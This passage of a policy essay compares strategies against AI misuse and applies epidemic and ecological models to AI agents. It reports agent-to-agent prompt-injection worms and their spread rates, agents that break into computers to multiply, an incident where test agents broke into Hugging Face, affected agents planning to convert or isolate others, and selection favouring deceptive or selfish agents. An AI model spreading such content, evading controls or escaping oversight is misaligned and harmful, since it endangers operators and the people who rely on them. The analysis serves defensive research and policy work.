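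Their central objection is that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train, the controls could fail suddenly, and the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on them instead of preparing. Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that they propose several layers of control, but several layers give extra protection only if they fail for different reasons. Chip licences, weight security and customer checks all lose much of their force once anyone can train a dangerous model cheaply or download one.

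Two cases from the 1990s give Kapoor and Narayanan some support. In both, officials sought restrictions that would have blocked a great deal of legitimate activity. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The restrictions eventually ended, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have banned all bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

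The encryption case also supports restricting access, because it shows that a government can lift a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody can recall released weights. This is a reason to delay a release when the danger is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep their new powers and extend them to each new technology, as governments have sometimes done. They say that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

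Kapoor and Narayanan find another precedent in software security. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to make it fail, have found flaws faster than any human. These tools are free to download, and defenders have gained a great deal from them. The parallel is weaker for the newest models, which can also do much of the skilled work of turning a flaw into an exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the earlier transition was painful, when 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They therefore see some value in short restrictions that give defenders time.

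Resilience is also hard to deliver. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is poor at all three because too many people can block a decision and procedures have multiplied. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is sensible advice, but following it may take longer than the few months before a capability spreads. Policymakers should compare the resilience they can realistically achieve with the restrictions they can realistically enforce, since either may fall well short of the plan.

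AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises another objection to the normal-technology view. It rejects the idea that policymakers can give low priority to risks they class as speculative, or wait to prepare until a risk is more immediate. The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. It is weaker for fraud or ordinary hacking, where small incidents give plenty of warning.

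In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By that September, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their minds on several points. They said they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve in some fields, such as cybersecurity, because they had played down how uneven its progress is. They now thought it plausible that AI would shift the advantage to attackers, and they called for urgent action.

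These changes led Kapoor and Narayanan to ask more of AI companies, including legal liability for what their agents do and better ways to control those agents. A regulator can enforce these demands because only a few companies run the most capable agents. The demands don't address criminals who run their own copy of a model, against whom Kapoor and Narayanan still rely on defences and resilience.

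### Targeting dangerous actors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for stopping dangerous individuals before they act. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", an imagined world where physics allows anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need rare material and a large industrial effort, so individuals can't build them. In the imagined world, governments could hardly ban glass, metal and electricity, so a few people would destroy cities even if almost everyone else behaved well.

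Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a small number, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

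Bostrom considers limiting technological development and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could work completely enough. He concludes that protection against easy nukes would require extremely effective preventive policing that detects and stops dangerous acts before anyone completes them. To show how far this might go, he describes a device that everyone would have to wear and that continuously records sound and images. He says effective global governance would also be necessary, partly because one country that refused to police its population would endanger the rest. He does not claim that the hypothesis is certainly true, and he acknowledges that such powers could produce tyranny.

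He demands near-perfect policing because small risks add up across many actors. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the police stop 900 of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 63% a year. If they stop 990, it is about 10%. Even if they stop all but one, the chance is 1% a year, or 63% over a century. Stopping 90% of dangerous people would be an extraordinary success in ordinary policing, but a society that cannot survive a single catastrophe needs much more.

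A common objection is that measures against misuse may be as dangerous as the misuse itself. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that proposed solutions to misuse raise the risk of totalitarianism and concentrated power. He wants many competing models, including open ones, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about how likely such a technology is, and nobody has measured that likelihood or the risk of tyranny.

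In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control even if critics object, because the security risks are real. American officials have already considered restricting open models and have reserved some access to frontier models for trusted partners. Leicht thinks the practical task is to find security measures that distribute some power instead of concentrating it all. This shifts the question from whether a government should have new powers to who can check how it uses them.

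Easy nukes may also be a poor model of current AI capabilities. In Bostrom's story, getting from the idea to the explosion takes almost no steps. A biological attack takes many, and Kapoor and Narayanan list obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment and applying practical know-how. Each step gives the authorities a chance to intervene without recording everyone's life. This objection weakens if AI or automated laboratories make the later steps easier, so it does not refute the hypothesis as a claim about future technology.

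The other difficulty is identifying the dangerous people. Suppose that 1,000 of them are hidden among 100 million users, and that a screening method detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, and miss the other 100 dangerous people. Investigators would have to examine more than 1,100 people for each dangerous one they found. Better information could improve these odds, but privacy limits how much monitoring is acceptable.

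Milder forms of targeting avoid some of these drawbacks. A company can check its customers and give sensitive help to verified researchers but not to unknown users, and it can ban anyone who repeatedly tries to get around its safeguards. Neither measure reaches people with private copies of a model, so the authorities have to look for other signs, such as suspicious purchases or stolen data. Targeting is therefore most useful when a few people pose most of the danger and have to do something visible before they can cause harm.

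### Protecting everyone

Preventive medicine has long faced a similar choice. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished between a high-risk strategy and a population strategy. In the high-risk strategy, doctors find the people most likely to fall ill and treat them, for example by giving drugs to patients with very high blood pressure. The population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in common foods.

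Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which becomes much more likely as the mother gets older. In his figures, mothers aged 40 and over had only about 13% of the affected babies, while mothers under 30 had about half because they had far more babies overall. Screening only mothers aged 40 and over would have missed most cases.

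The same thing can happen with a widespread AI capability. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous people each have a 1% chance per year of causing a harmful event, while 100 million ordinary users each have a one-in-a-million chance, perhaps through carelessness or a passing temptation. On average, the dangerous people would cause 10 events a year and the ordinary users would cause 100. Stopping all 1,000 dangerous people would prevent 10 events a year, while a measure that made every event 10% less likely would prevent 11.

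This comparison counts every event equally. Dangerous people may also plan more carefully and choose more damaging targets, so their few events could do most of the damage. If an event caused by an ordinary user does one unit of harm and an event caused by a dangerous person does *s* units, the dangerous group does 10*s* units of harm a year and everyone else does 100. The two groups do equal harm when *s* is 10.

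| Harm from one event by a dangerous person | Yearly harm from the 1,000 dangerous people | Yearly harm from the 100 million others | Share of the 1,000 to stop, to match a 10% cut for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 | 100 | Stopping all of them is not enough |
| 10 units | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 100 units | 1,000 | 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 units | 10,000 | 100 | About 10% |

The last column comes from setting the benefits of the two strategies equal. A 10% cut for everyone prevents *s* + 10 units of harm. Stopping a share *f* of the dangerous group prevents 10*sf* units, so *f* has to be 0.1 + 1/*s*. When severity is equal, *f* would have to exceed 1, so targeting cannot prevent as much harm as the general cut. When the dangerous group's events are 100 times worse, stopping 110 of its 1,000 people prevents as much harm as the general cut.

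Skilled attackers may also get around the general measure completely. It would then prevent only 10 units of harm, all from ordinary users. With events 100 times worse, the police would match it by stopping 10 of the 1,000 dangerous people. Policymakers therefore need to know who a defence works against as well as how many attempts it stops.

General measures also cost money. If this one costs each of the 100 million users $1 a year, the total is $100 million a year. If severity is equal, it prevents 11 events, so it pays for itself only if the average event does more than about $9 million of damage. Rose's "prevention paradox" is a related political problem. A measure can do a lot of good for a population but offer very little to each person who takes part, so people have little reason to support it.

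The medical comparison fails in one important respect, because attackers adapt to the measures used against them, whereas high blood pressure doesn't adapt to a drug. The benefit of a measure can therefore shrink after it is introduced. A measure that achieves a 10% reduction in a trial might achieve a much smaller one a year later.

In medicine, the person at high risk is usually the person who will suffer, but misuse involves both potential attackers and potential victims, so a government can apply a high-risk strategy to either group. It can give extra help to hospitals, schools and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan identify as poorly defended, without first working out who will attack them. These organisations have known locations and usually want the help, so they are far easier to find than terrorists. This approach keeps much of the efficiency of Rose's high-risk strategy and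 avoids most of the surveillance needed to identify attackers.

### Questions for choosing a strategy

A policymaker can choose among these strategies by asking five questions about a particular AI capability. The answers matter more than whether AI in general is a normal technology, because the ability to write fraudulent messages and the ability to make pathogens may call for opposite policies.

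| Question | Favours restricting access | Favours targeting dangerous actors | Favours protecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people hold the capability? | A few developers, with no open equivalent | Many, but an identifiable few carry most of the danger | Many, with the danger spread among them |
| How bad could one event be? | Catastrophic | Much worse when the dangerous few cause it | Serious, but society can recover |
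| Does a defence exist? | Not yet | Only a partial one | Yes, and it works for most potential victims |
| How much time is there? | Enough for a delay to let a defence finish | Enough to find people before they act | Too little to stop the spread, but enough to install the defence |
| How valuable is legitimate use? | Low, or limited to specialists whom companies can verify | High for most users | High, especially for defenders |

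The answers will sometimes conflict, and some should count more than others. If many people already have a capability, restricting access is not an option, however severe the danger, because it is too late to withhold it. If a single event would be catastrophic and no defence exists, a temporary restriction can be justified even when it greatly burdens legitimate users, provided that few people have the capability and somebody uses the time to build a defence.

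Protecting everyone is now the best approach to AI that can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. Anyone can already download a capable open-weight model, so a ban would mainly affect people who obey it. *Will AI Break the Internet?*, an opinion piece, describes apparent amateurs using AI to hack more than 100 companies, some for as little as $50 per successful break-in. Many flaws can be repaired, and defenders need the same tools to find them. Hospitals and utilities should get extra help because one attack there could do much more damage and repairs take longer. The police can still pursue the most destructive groups.

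Suppose instead that a developer has a closed model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, and that no open-weight model comes close. Few people have access, one event could kill millions, and no vaccine is ready. Most users lose little if the model refuses such requests, and the developer can vet researchers who need fuller answers. Restricting access is the best first choice, even if it lasts only a year, because that year could go into researching vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment.

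If an equally capable model then appears with open weights, the potential harm is just as severe, but the number of actors with the capability may rise from hundreds to millions, and customer checks no longer cover all of them. The government would have to focus on the steps that still require physical materials, look for people trying to obtain those materials, and speed up any protection it had begun while access was restricted. If it had begun none, the restriction would only have delayed the danger.

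## Using epidemic models to predict and limit spread

Epidemiologists predict an outbreak by tracking how many people have a disease, how fast they pass it on and how fast they recover. The equations they use can also describe other things that pass from one holder to the next, including a dangerous AI capability. A modeller must first decide what is spreading, because that determines who can catch it, what counts as contact and whether anyone recovers.

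### Know-how, copies and malicious content

A capability spreads among people and firms when they get a copy of a file or learn how to use it. For example, someone hears about an open-weight model, downloads it and finds instructions on a forum.

Malicious content can also spread among AI agents. An agent reads a message or file that contains harmful instructions, adopts them and repeats them in something other agents read. In an epidemic model, an agent that has adopted the instructions is infected, and contact occurs when another agent reads what it wrote. An infected agent can recover because an operator can wipe its memory.

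Agents might also multiply by copying themselves. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models an economy in which agents with more resources make more copies, but notes that official reports on the Hugging Face attack do not suggest this happened. The reports better fit the spread of ideas, in which deviant agents persuade others to join them. Limiting computing power would slow agents that copy themselves but do little to slow an idea spreading among agents already running.

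*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts sessions rather than models, because the same model can misbehave in one session and work normally in another. The malicious content is in the text an agent is working with and does not change the model's weights.

### The basic model

Let I be the share of a population that is affected, b the rate at which each case causes new ones, and g the rate at which cases recover. The share changes over time according to

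dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − gI.

The first term counts new cases. It includes the factor 1 − I because only contacts with unaffected members can produce a new case. The second term counts recoveries. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that those who recover can become affected again.

At the start almost nobody is affected, so 1 − I is close to 1 and the affected share, I, changes at a rate of about (b − g)I. It grows if b/g is above 1 and shrinks if b/g is below 1. A case lasts 1/g days on average and causes b new cases a day, so one case causes an average of b/g new cases in a population with no protection. Epidemiologists call b/g the reproduction number, or R.

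Growth stops when new cases equal recoveries. Setting b(1 − I) equal to g gives a long-run share of 1 − g/b.

If b is 0.6 a day and g is 0.2 a day, a case lasts five days and causes three others, so R is 3. In the long run, 67% of the population is affected at any time. Early on, the number of cases doubles about every 1.7 days. An outbreak that starts with one case per million people affects only 0.3% of the population by day 20 but about a third by day 34, so someone who waits for clear signs of trouble has very little time to act.

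Protection stops the outbreak by preventing some contacts from causing new cases. If a share v of the population has complete protection, each early case causes R(1 − v) others, which falls below 1 once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. This protection threshold is 67% when R is 3. If the protection works only 80% of the time, coverage has to reach 83% (67% divided by 0.8). If it works only half the time, even universal coverage is not enough, because R would fall only to 1.5 and a third of the population would still be affected in the long run.

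Faster recovery also lowers R. With b at 0.6, the outbreak dies out if operators clean up the average case in less than 1.7 days instead of five.

Reducing R below 1 does not prevent new outbreaks from starting. Wu and colleagues treat these separately, as cases where an agent adopts an unsafe strategy without getting it from another agent. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of doing this, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a large enough population will almost certainly produce some. When R is below 1, each initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. That is ten cases when R is 0.9 and two when R is 0.5, so reducing R well below 1 is worthwhile.

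### Downloaded weights have no recovery term

The model gives a very different answer for open weights. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, so g is zero and the equation becomes

dI/dt = bI(1 − I).

The share now rises until everyone who wants the model has it. The reproduction number, b/g, is not finite because g is zero. Halving the spread rate, b, only delays the result. Starting from one person in a million, the model reaches half the population in 23 days at a spread rate of 0.6 a day, and in 46 days at 0.3.

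People don't even need to meet an existing user, since they can find the model on a public website. A better equation for downloads adds a constant rate a, at which people find the model by themselves:

dI/dt = (a + bI)(1 − I).

Even if b were zero, everyone would eventually get the model, so there is no threshold for a government to push the spread below.

People who delete a model or lose interest in it can download it again from anyone who has a copy, and those who switch to a newer model usually gain capability. A government can persuade hosting sites to remove a model, which lowers *a* and perhaps *b*. The delay adds to the lag *L* in the preparation margin, *W* + *L* − *D*, but a defence has to be ready by the time the delay ends.

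Harmful use, unlike possession, can decline. A fraudster may stop because the police arrest him, a bank closes his accounts or the fraud no longer pays. A modeller can therefore use one equation for possession, which only rises, and another for active misuse, with a recovery term for people who stop. Policy on open weights has to focus mostly on reducing active misuse, through the avoidance, defence and remedy that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

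### Contagion among AI agents in simulations

Malicious content passed between agents fits the basic model much better, and researchers have begun to measure parts of it. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early large simulation with up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. In each round, the agents chatted in random pairs, and a malicious image could pass from the agent asking questions to the one answering. Each agent kept only a limited number of recent images, so an infected agent recovered when newer images replaced the malicious one.

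Let β be the chance that an affected asker passes on the image, and γ the chance that an affected agent recovers in a given round. An affected agent asks in only half the rounds, so b in the basic model is β/2, while g is γ. The outbreak dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the long-run share of affected agents is 1 − 2γ/β.

Nearly all of the million agents were affected within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues started that run with 1,024 affected agents rather than one to reduce computation. Their formula implies that starting with one would have added at least 14 rounds. Reaching a billion agents instead of a million would add about as many, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population. Size alone therefore gives a population little protection. Shortening the agents' memory slowed the spread somewhat. In one test with 256 agents, 90% were affected by about round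 18 when each agent remembered ten images, and by about round 23 when each remembered two.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents that has about 40,000 active copies. In 63% of 2,250 trials on an isolated network, malicious content established itself in an agent, made the agent act on it and spread to another agent. The rate ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model. They then used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, assuming each had five contacts per cycle of interaction.

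If operators cleaned 5% of affected agents per cycle, the projected long-run share of agents affected was 95% to 97%. If they cleaned half, it was 37% to 58%. The outbreak died out only when the researchers both limited each agent to contact with one other per cycle and had half the affected agents cleaned. They conclude that frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself. Their formula, however, implies that cleaning alone would be enough at 67% per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. Whether anyone could clean agents at that rate depends on how long a cycle lasts, which is not specified in the projection.

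The projection also shows that partial measures achieve little when R is far above 1. The strictest written safety instructions Zhang and colleagues tested cut the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. With five contacts and 5% cleaning, their formula predicts that this would lower the long-run share only from 96% to 95%. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the harmful actions in their tests but not the spread, so agents became carriers without symptoms. Isolating an agent's tools from its permanent settings stopped the spread completely. OpenClaw already offered this protection, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had it switched on.

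Warnings worked better in other experiments. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuading each other, in teams of six and along chains of up to ten transmissions. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. This may be because the ideas came from another agent, so a warned agent could treat them with suspicion. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the content had often reached the same settings file as the warning, and the models gave both equal authority.

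If an affected agent passes on an idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the most capable models tended to resist better, and that harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones. The ideas also changed as agents retold them. After several transmissions, one message about the supremacy of AI had turned into talk of writing monitoring scripts. Rapid spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lot of harm, and the researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

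*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring a reproduction number. It simulated groups of 30 assistants, each working for a different person, that could affect each other only through files their users shared. Content spreading through these files eventually reached 60% to 80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90% to 100% of those running two other models. Each assistant affected early caused an average of 1.3 to 2.1 new cases, depending on the model. This figure later fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained.

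Cases in these groups rose in a nearly straight line, by about one every two time steps, because an assistant could be affected only after its user gave it a contaminated file. In smaller simulations, when an unaffected assistant read a file, the file was contaminated 18% to 55% of the time, and the assistant then adopted the content 69% to 100% of the time. The estimates of R are rough because they come from three runs per model, and a single assistant that affected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

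Wu and colleagues express R as the number of contacts an agent has while affected, multiplied by the chance that each contact adopts the behaviour. They tested the second factor with 20 tasks on each of four model set-ups. Agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks they took over from a simulated agent that was already doing harm. If the chance of adoption were 40%, the behaviour would spread once an affected agent had more than 2.5 contacts. At 95%, it would spread with barely more than one. But the researchers measured whether agents did harm, not whether they passed the behaviour on, and they did not observe a full cascade.

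They also looked for contacts nobody had planned. In one widely used testing tool, two agents' separate work environments could exchange data through a default network connection, and switching off the network stopped the exchange. An operator who counts only the agents that are supposed to communicate may therefore underestimate R.

### When a few agents have most of the contacts

The basic epidemic model assumes that every agent is equally likely to come into contact with every other, which is rarely realistic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in the connections between agents can dramatically change how the whole group behaves.

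Suppose that 10% of agents have 18 contacts each while affected, the other 90% have two, and each contact has a 30% chance of passing on the content. The average agent has 3.6 contacts, which suggests that R is about 1.1 and the problem is almost under control.

The true figure is 3. The well-connected tenth take part in half of all contacts, so half of all new cases occur among them. The average new case therefore has 10 contacts rather than 3.6, and 30% of 10 is 3.

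| Who has complete protection | R |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 |
| 10% of agents, at random | 2.7 |
| 67% of agents, at random | 1.0 |
| The best-connected 10% | 0.3 |

Protecting the best-connected tenth of agents works much better than protecting two-thirds at random. Protecting three-quarters of that tenth, or 7.5% of all agents, would bring R just below 1.

Spread was similarly uneven in the 30-assistant simulations. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the content to no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three assistants that spread it most were each the most widely read in their group. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore recommends screening the files of the most-read assistants first, although it did not test this. The benefit would probably vary by model, since no GPT-5.6 Luna assistant affected more than three others.

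This strategy requires knowing which agents are best connected. A company can identify them from its records of which agents read which files. No one has such records for agents that meet on the open internet, where contacts also change quickly. For downloaded models, the best-connected points are the large hosting sites, but protecting them achieves less because a model removed from one site can still reach everyone from another.

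### Where the comparison with disease misleads

Unlike a virus, an attacker can choose whom to infect. In the example above, an attacker who starts with a well-connected agent causes 5.4 new cases directly, compared with 0.6 from an ordinary agent. The attacker can also start again whenever an outbreak dies out, or look for a group that has no protection. Coverage that would stop a natural outbreak may therefore fail against someone who knows where the gaps are. Many attackers don't need contagion. If a criminal uses AI to break into 1,000 companies one by one, no victim has to infect another, so R does not measure that danger.

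Attackers can also raise b by searching for content that spreads better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 development runs to find content that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. The search on Grok 4.6 was abandoned after 571 runs because of the cost, and the paper warns that this does not show the model is immune. A model's resistance is partly a measure of how much an attacker has to spend, and that amount may fall as better tools for finding weaknesses become more widely available.

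Unlike pathogens, agents can plan. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw affected agents discuss how to convert or isolate the ones that had not adopted their ideas. Quarantine may work less well against agents that look for ways around it. Agents can also question what they read, which can help defenders. Wu and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents coped better with faulty members when the agents challenged each other's work.

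People who recover from a disease are often immune for a while, so an outbreak can end on its own. Agents don't gain this immunity, so an agent that has been reset can be infected again by the same content if the file containing it is still in use. In the 30-assistant simulations, one contaminated file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 cases in its group. This resembles cholera more than influenza, because a contaminated water supply can keep infecting new people after the first patients have recovered. Operators therefore have to clean the shared files as well as the agents' memories.

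Agents with permanent memory also don't seem to recover by themselves. In all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence tests, the malicious content remained after five restarts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found no measurable loss from memory over 15 time steps. The agents that Gu and colleagues simulated in 2024 forgot only because their memory was so short. For agents with permanent memory, g may depend entirely on what operators do.

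Vaccinating a country takes months, but a company can add a warning to all its agents in a single update, so the comparison with disease is too pessimistic in this respect. However, a faulty update can also reach all the agents at once, and agents built on the same model share its weaknesses. Either problem can make many agents fail at once without any spread between them, and Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of networks of agents. An investigator who mistook such a failure for contagion would waste time looking for the first case.

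Hardly anyone has measured the parameters of epidemic models outside a simulation, and this is the models' greatest practical weakness. Zhang and colleagues measured how often transmission succeeded but assumed the figure of five contacts. The 30-assistant study measured time in steps that do not correspond to hours or days. Wu and colleagues say that estimating contact and recovery rates would require experiments on whole groups of agents with detailed monitoring.

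Uncertainty about a single input can greatly change the model's results. Suppose that b is 0.6 a day, but operators know only that they take between two and ten days to clean up a case. R could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 6, and the protection threshold could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, which is too wide a range for setting a coverage target. The model is more reliable for ranking measures. In the example of uneven contact, protecting the best-connected tenth of agents lowers R far more than protecting a random tenth, whatever the chance of transmission.

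## Using ecology and evolution to understand populations of AI systems

Epidemic models follow one thing as it spreads through a population that otherwise stays the same. Ecologists study populations whose members compete for food and space, depend on other species and leave different numbers of offspring. Similarly, AI agents compete for computing power and customers and rely on each other's work. Their owners copy the ones that perform well and drop the rest. These processes can change what most agents are like even if no harmful idea passes from one agent to another.

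*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. The reliability of each indicator depends on how well the assumptions of its ecological model fit AI.

### When a larger population grows faster

In the basic epidemic model, each case causes the most new cases at the start, when almost everyone is still unaffected. In some animal populations, by contrast, each individual does worse when there are few others. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. When cooperation matters enough, a population below a certain size declines and one above it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

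Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask whether AI agents that break into computers in order to run more agents could behave like this. Let N be the number of agents and p(N) the chance that their joint attempt to gain computing power succeeds. A success adds κN agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example because operators find them and shut them down. The expected change in each period is

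N(κp(N) − μ),

so the population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ. When agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many others there are, and the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. When they share discoveries, p(N) rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

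Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together.

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time, but a population needs a 20% success rate to grow. If β is 0.035, doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate only to 12%. The test looks reassuring, but the rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger population of the same agents grows.

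Small changes in the inputs move the threshold a lot. It falls to 86 agents if β is 0.07 and rises to about 13,400 if β is 0.0175. A laboratory that measured β from a few small groups could easily be wrong by that much. This sensitivity can also help defenders. If operators shut agents down 25% faster, growth requires a success rate of 25%, and the threshold in the original example rises from 463 to about 2,900.

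Crawley and Tanaka point to a gap in testing, though they don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, but its published results on cyber-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and to re-estimate the threshold for every new generation of models.

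Two of their assumptions favour growth. One is that agents never run out of computers to take over or passwords to steal. In nature, competition for resources slows population growth, and scarcity would do the same here by lowering κ. The other is that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. Ten thousand intruders would probably attract more attention than 16, and if losses rise fast enough with size, the population may never take off.

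A switch from decline to growth is one example of what Hammond and colleagues call a phase transition, an abrupt change in a whole system after a small change in its conditions. Fast automated systems can also shift suddenly through feedback, without growing in number. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to each other's trades. Later research concluded that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Trading halted temporarily during the crash, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar compulsory pauses for groups of AI agents whose behaviour crosses set limits.

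### Why selection works against sharing

Selection can change a population even if it crosses no threshold. Hammond and colleagues compare training one model to the development of a single organism. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which models to use, copy or ban, and those decisions act on the population much as natural selection does. This process can favor harmful agents even if nobody wants them. For example, if deceptive agents win more negotiations and customers choose agents by their results, deception can spread through the market.

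Chassang studies this kind of selection in a made-up economy run entirely by AI agents. Half grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every agent plants a crop and meets a random partner who grows the other one. They make beer only if both agree to trade. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die, and agents that have invested more have a better chance of winning each vacant place. The new farm inherits the winner's principles.

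Beer given to humans can't pay for new farms, so generous farms expand more slowly. Suppose 1% of farms in a large population keep all their beer and the rest give away half. If every farm trades and the whole population turns over each round, the ratio of selfish to generous farms doubles each round. Selfish farms are a majority after seven rounds and make up 91% after ten, although no individual farm has become less generous.

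Human groups can sustain generosity towards their own members because it helps the group prosper. But whatever Chassang's agents give to humans leaves the agents' economy, so even a population of only generous farms grows no faster for being generous.

The agents do have some power over each other, because a farm without a trading partner produces no beer. Generous farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones. But while selfish farms are rare, a farm that shares and trades with anyone does just as well as one that refuses selfish partners. Farms can therefore lose the habit of refusing without penalty, and then nothing stops selfish farms from spreading. Strict enforcers prevent this by also refusing to trade with any farm that lacks a rule like their own.

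### Why strict enforcers lose in the long run

Strict enforcement works well against a small invasion of selfish farms. If enforcers make up 80% of farms and give half their beer to humans, each finds a willing partner 80% of the time and invests an average of 0.4 units of beer per round. Selfish farms keep everything they make, but they can trade only with the other 20% of farms, so they invest an average of 0.2 units. Enforcers therefore expand faster, and the invasion fails.

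If enforcers fall to 60% of farms, however, they invest only 0.3 units each and selfish farms invest 0.4. The tipping point comes when a third of farms are selfish, so selfish farms need to reach only a third of the population by chance to take over from enforcers, while enforcers need to reach two-thirds to take over from selfish farms. If random changes keep producing a few farms of each type, the population will eventually cross the tipping point in both directions, but much more often towards selfishness.

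Chassang calculates how likely selfish farms and enforcers are to take over a population of N farms, where each enforcer gives a share s of its beer to humans. He assumes that farms are replaced one at a time and that each type is equally likely to change into the other. The descendants of one selfish farm take over a population of enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1), and the descendants of one enforcer take over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1). With 10 farms and s at 0.5, these probabilities are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 20,000.

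When changes are very rare, the population spends almost all its time as entirely one type or the other. The share of time it spends as enforcers is the second chance divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

If enforcers give humans half of their beer (s = 0.5) and there are 10 farms, (1 − s)^(N−1) is 1/512, so the share is 1/513, or about 0.2%. If they give humans only 10%, the share is 28% with 10 farms and 0.003% with 100.

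These figures describe the very long run, which may never arrive. With 100 farms and s = 0.5, a single selfish newcomer has about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over, so a population of strict enforcers would in practice be safe from newcomers that arrived one at a time. The more realistic danger is that many farms change at once and push the population past the tipping point.

Chassang calls his remedy pragmatic enforcement. In the mathematical version, pragmatic farms share and enforce only when they form a large majority. In a minority, they trade with anyone and keep all their beer, so they never expand more slowly than selfish farms. With suitable thresholds, and again with very rare changes, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. The drawback is that humans receive nothing while pragmatic farms are in the minority.

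### What happened in the simulations

Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, making the decisions. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and he ran ten for each starting rule. Every farm had a constitution, a short list of written principles that its trading partner could read. All the farms started with a promise to give humans at least half of the beer, although pragmatic farms promised only 30% when their partner made no such commitment. Pragmatic farms also relaxed their trading rules when average sharing in the population fell below 40%.

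In each round, 40 farms died. Each farm also had a one in four chance of having one of its principles replaced with a new one based on its latest results. Each farm then revised its whole list of principles.

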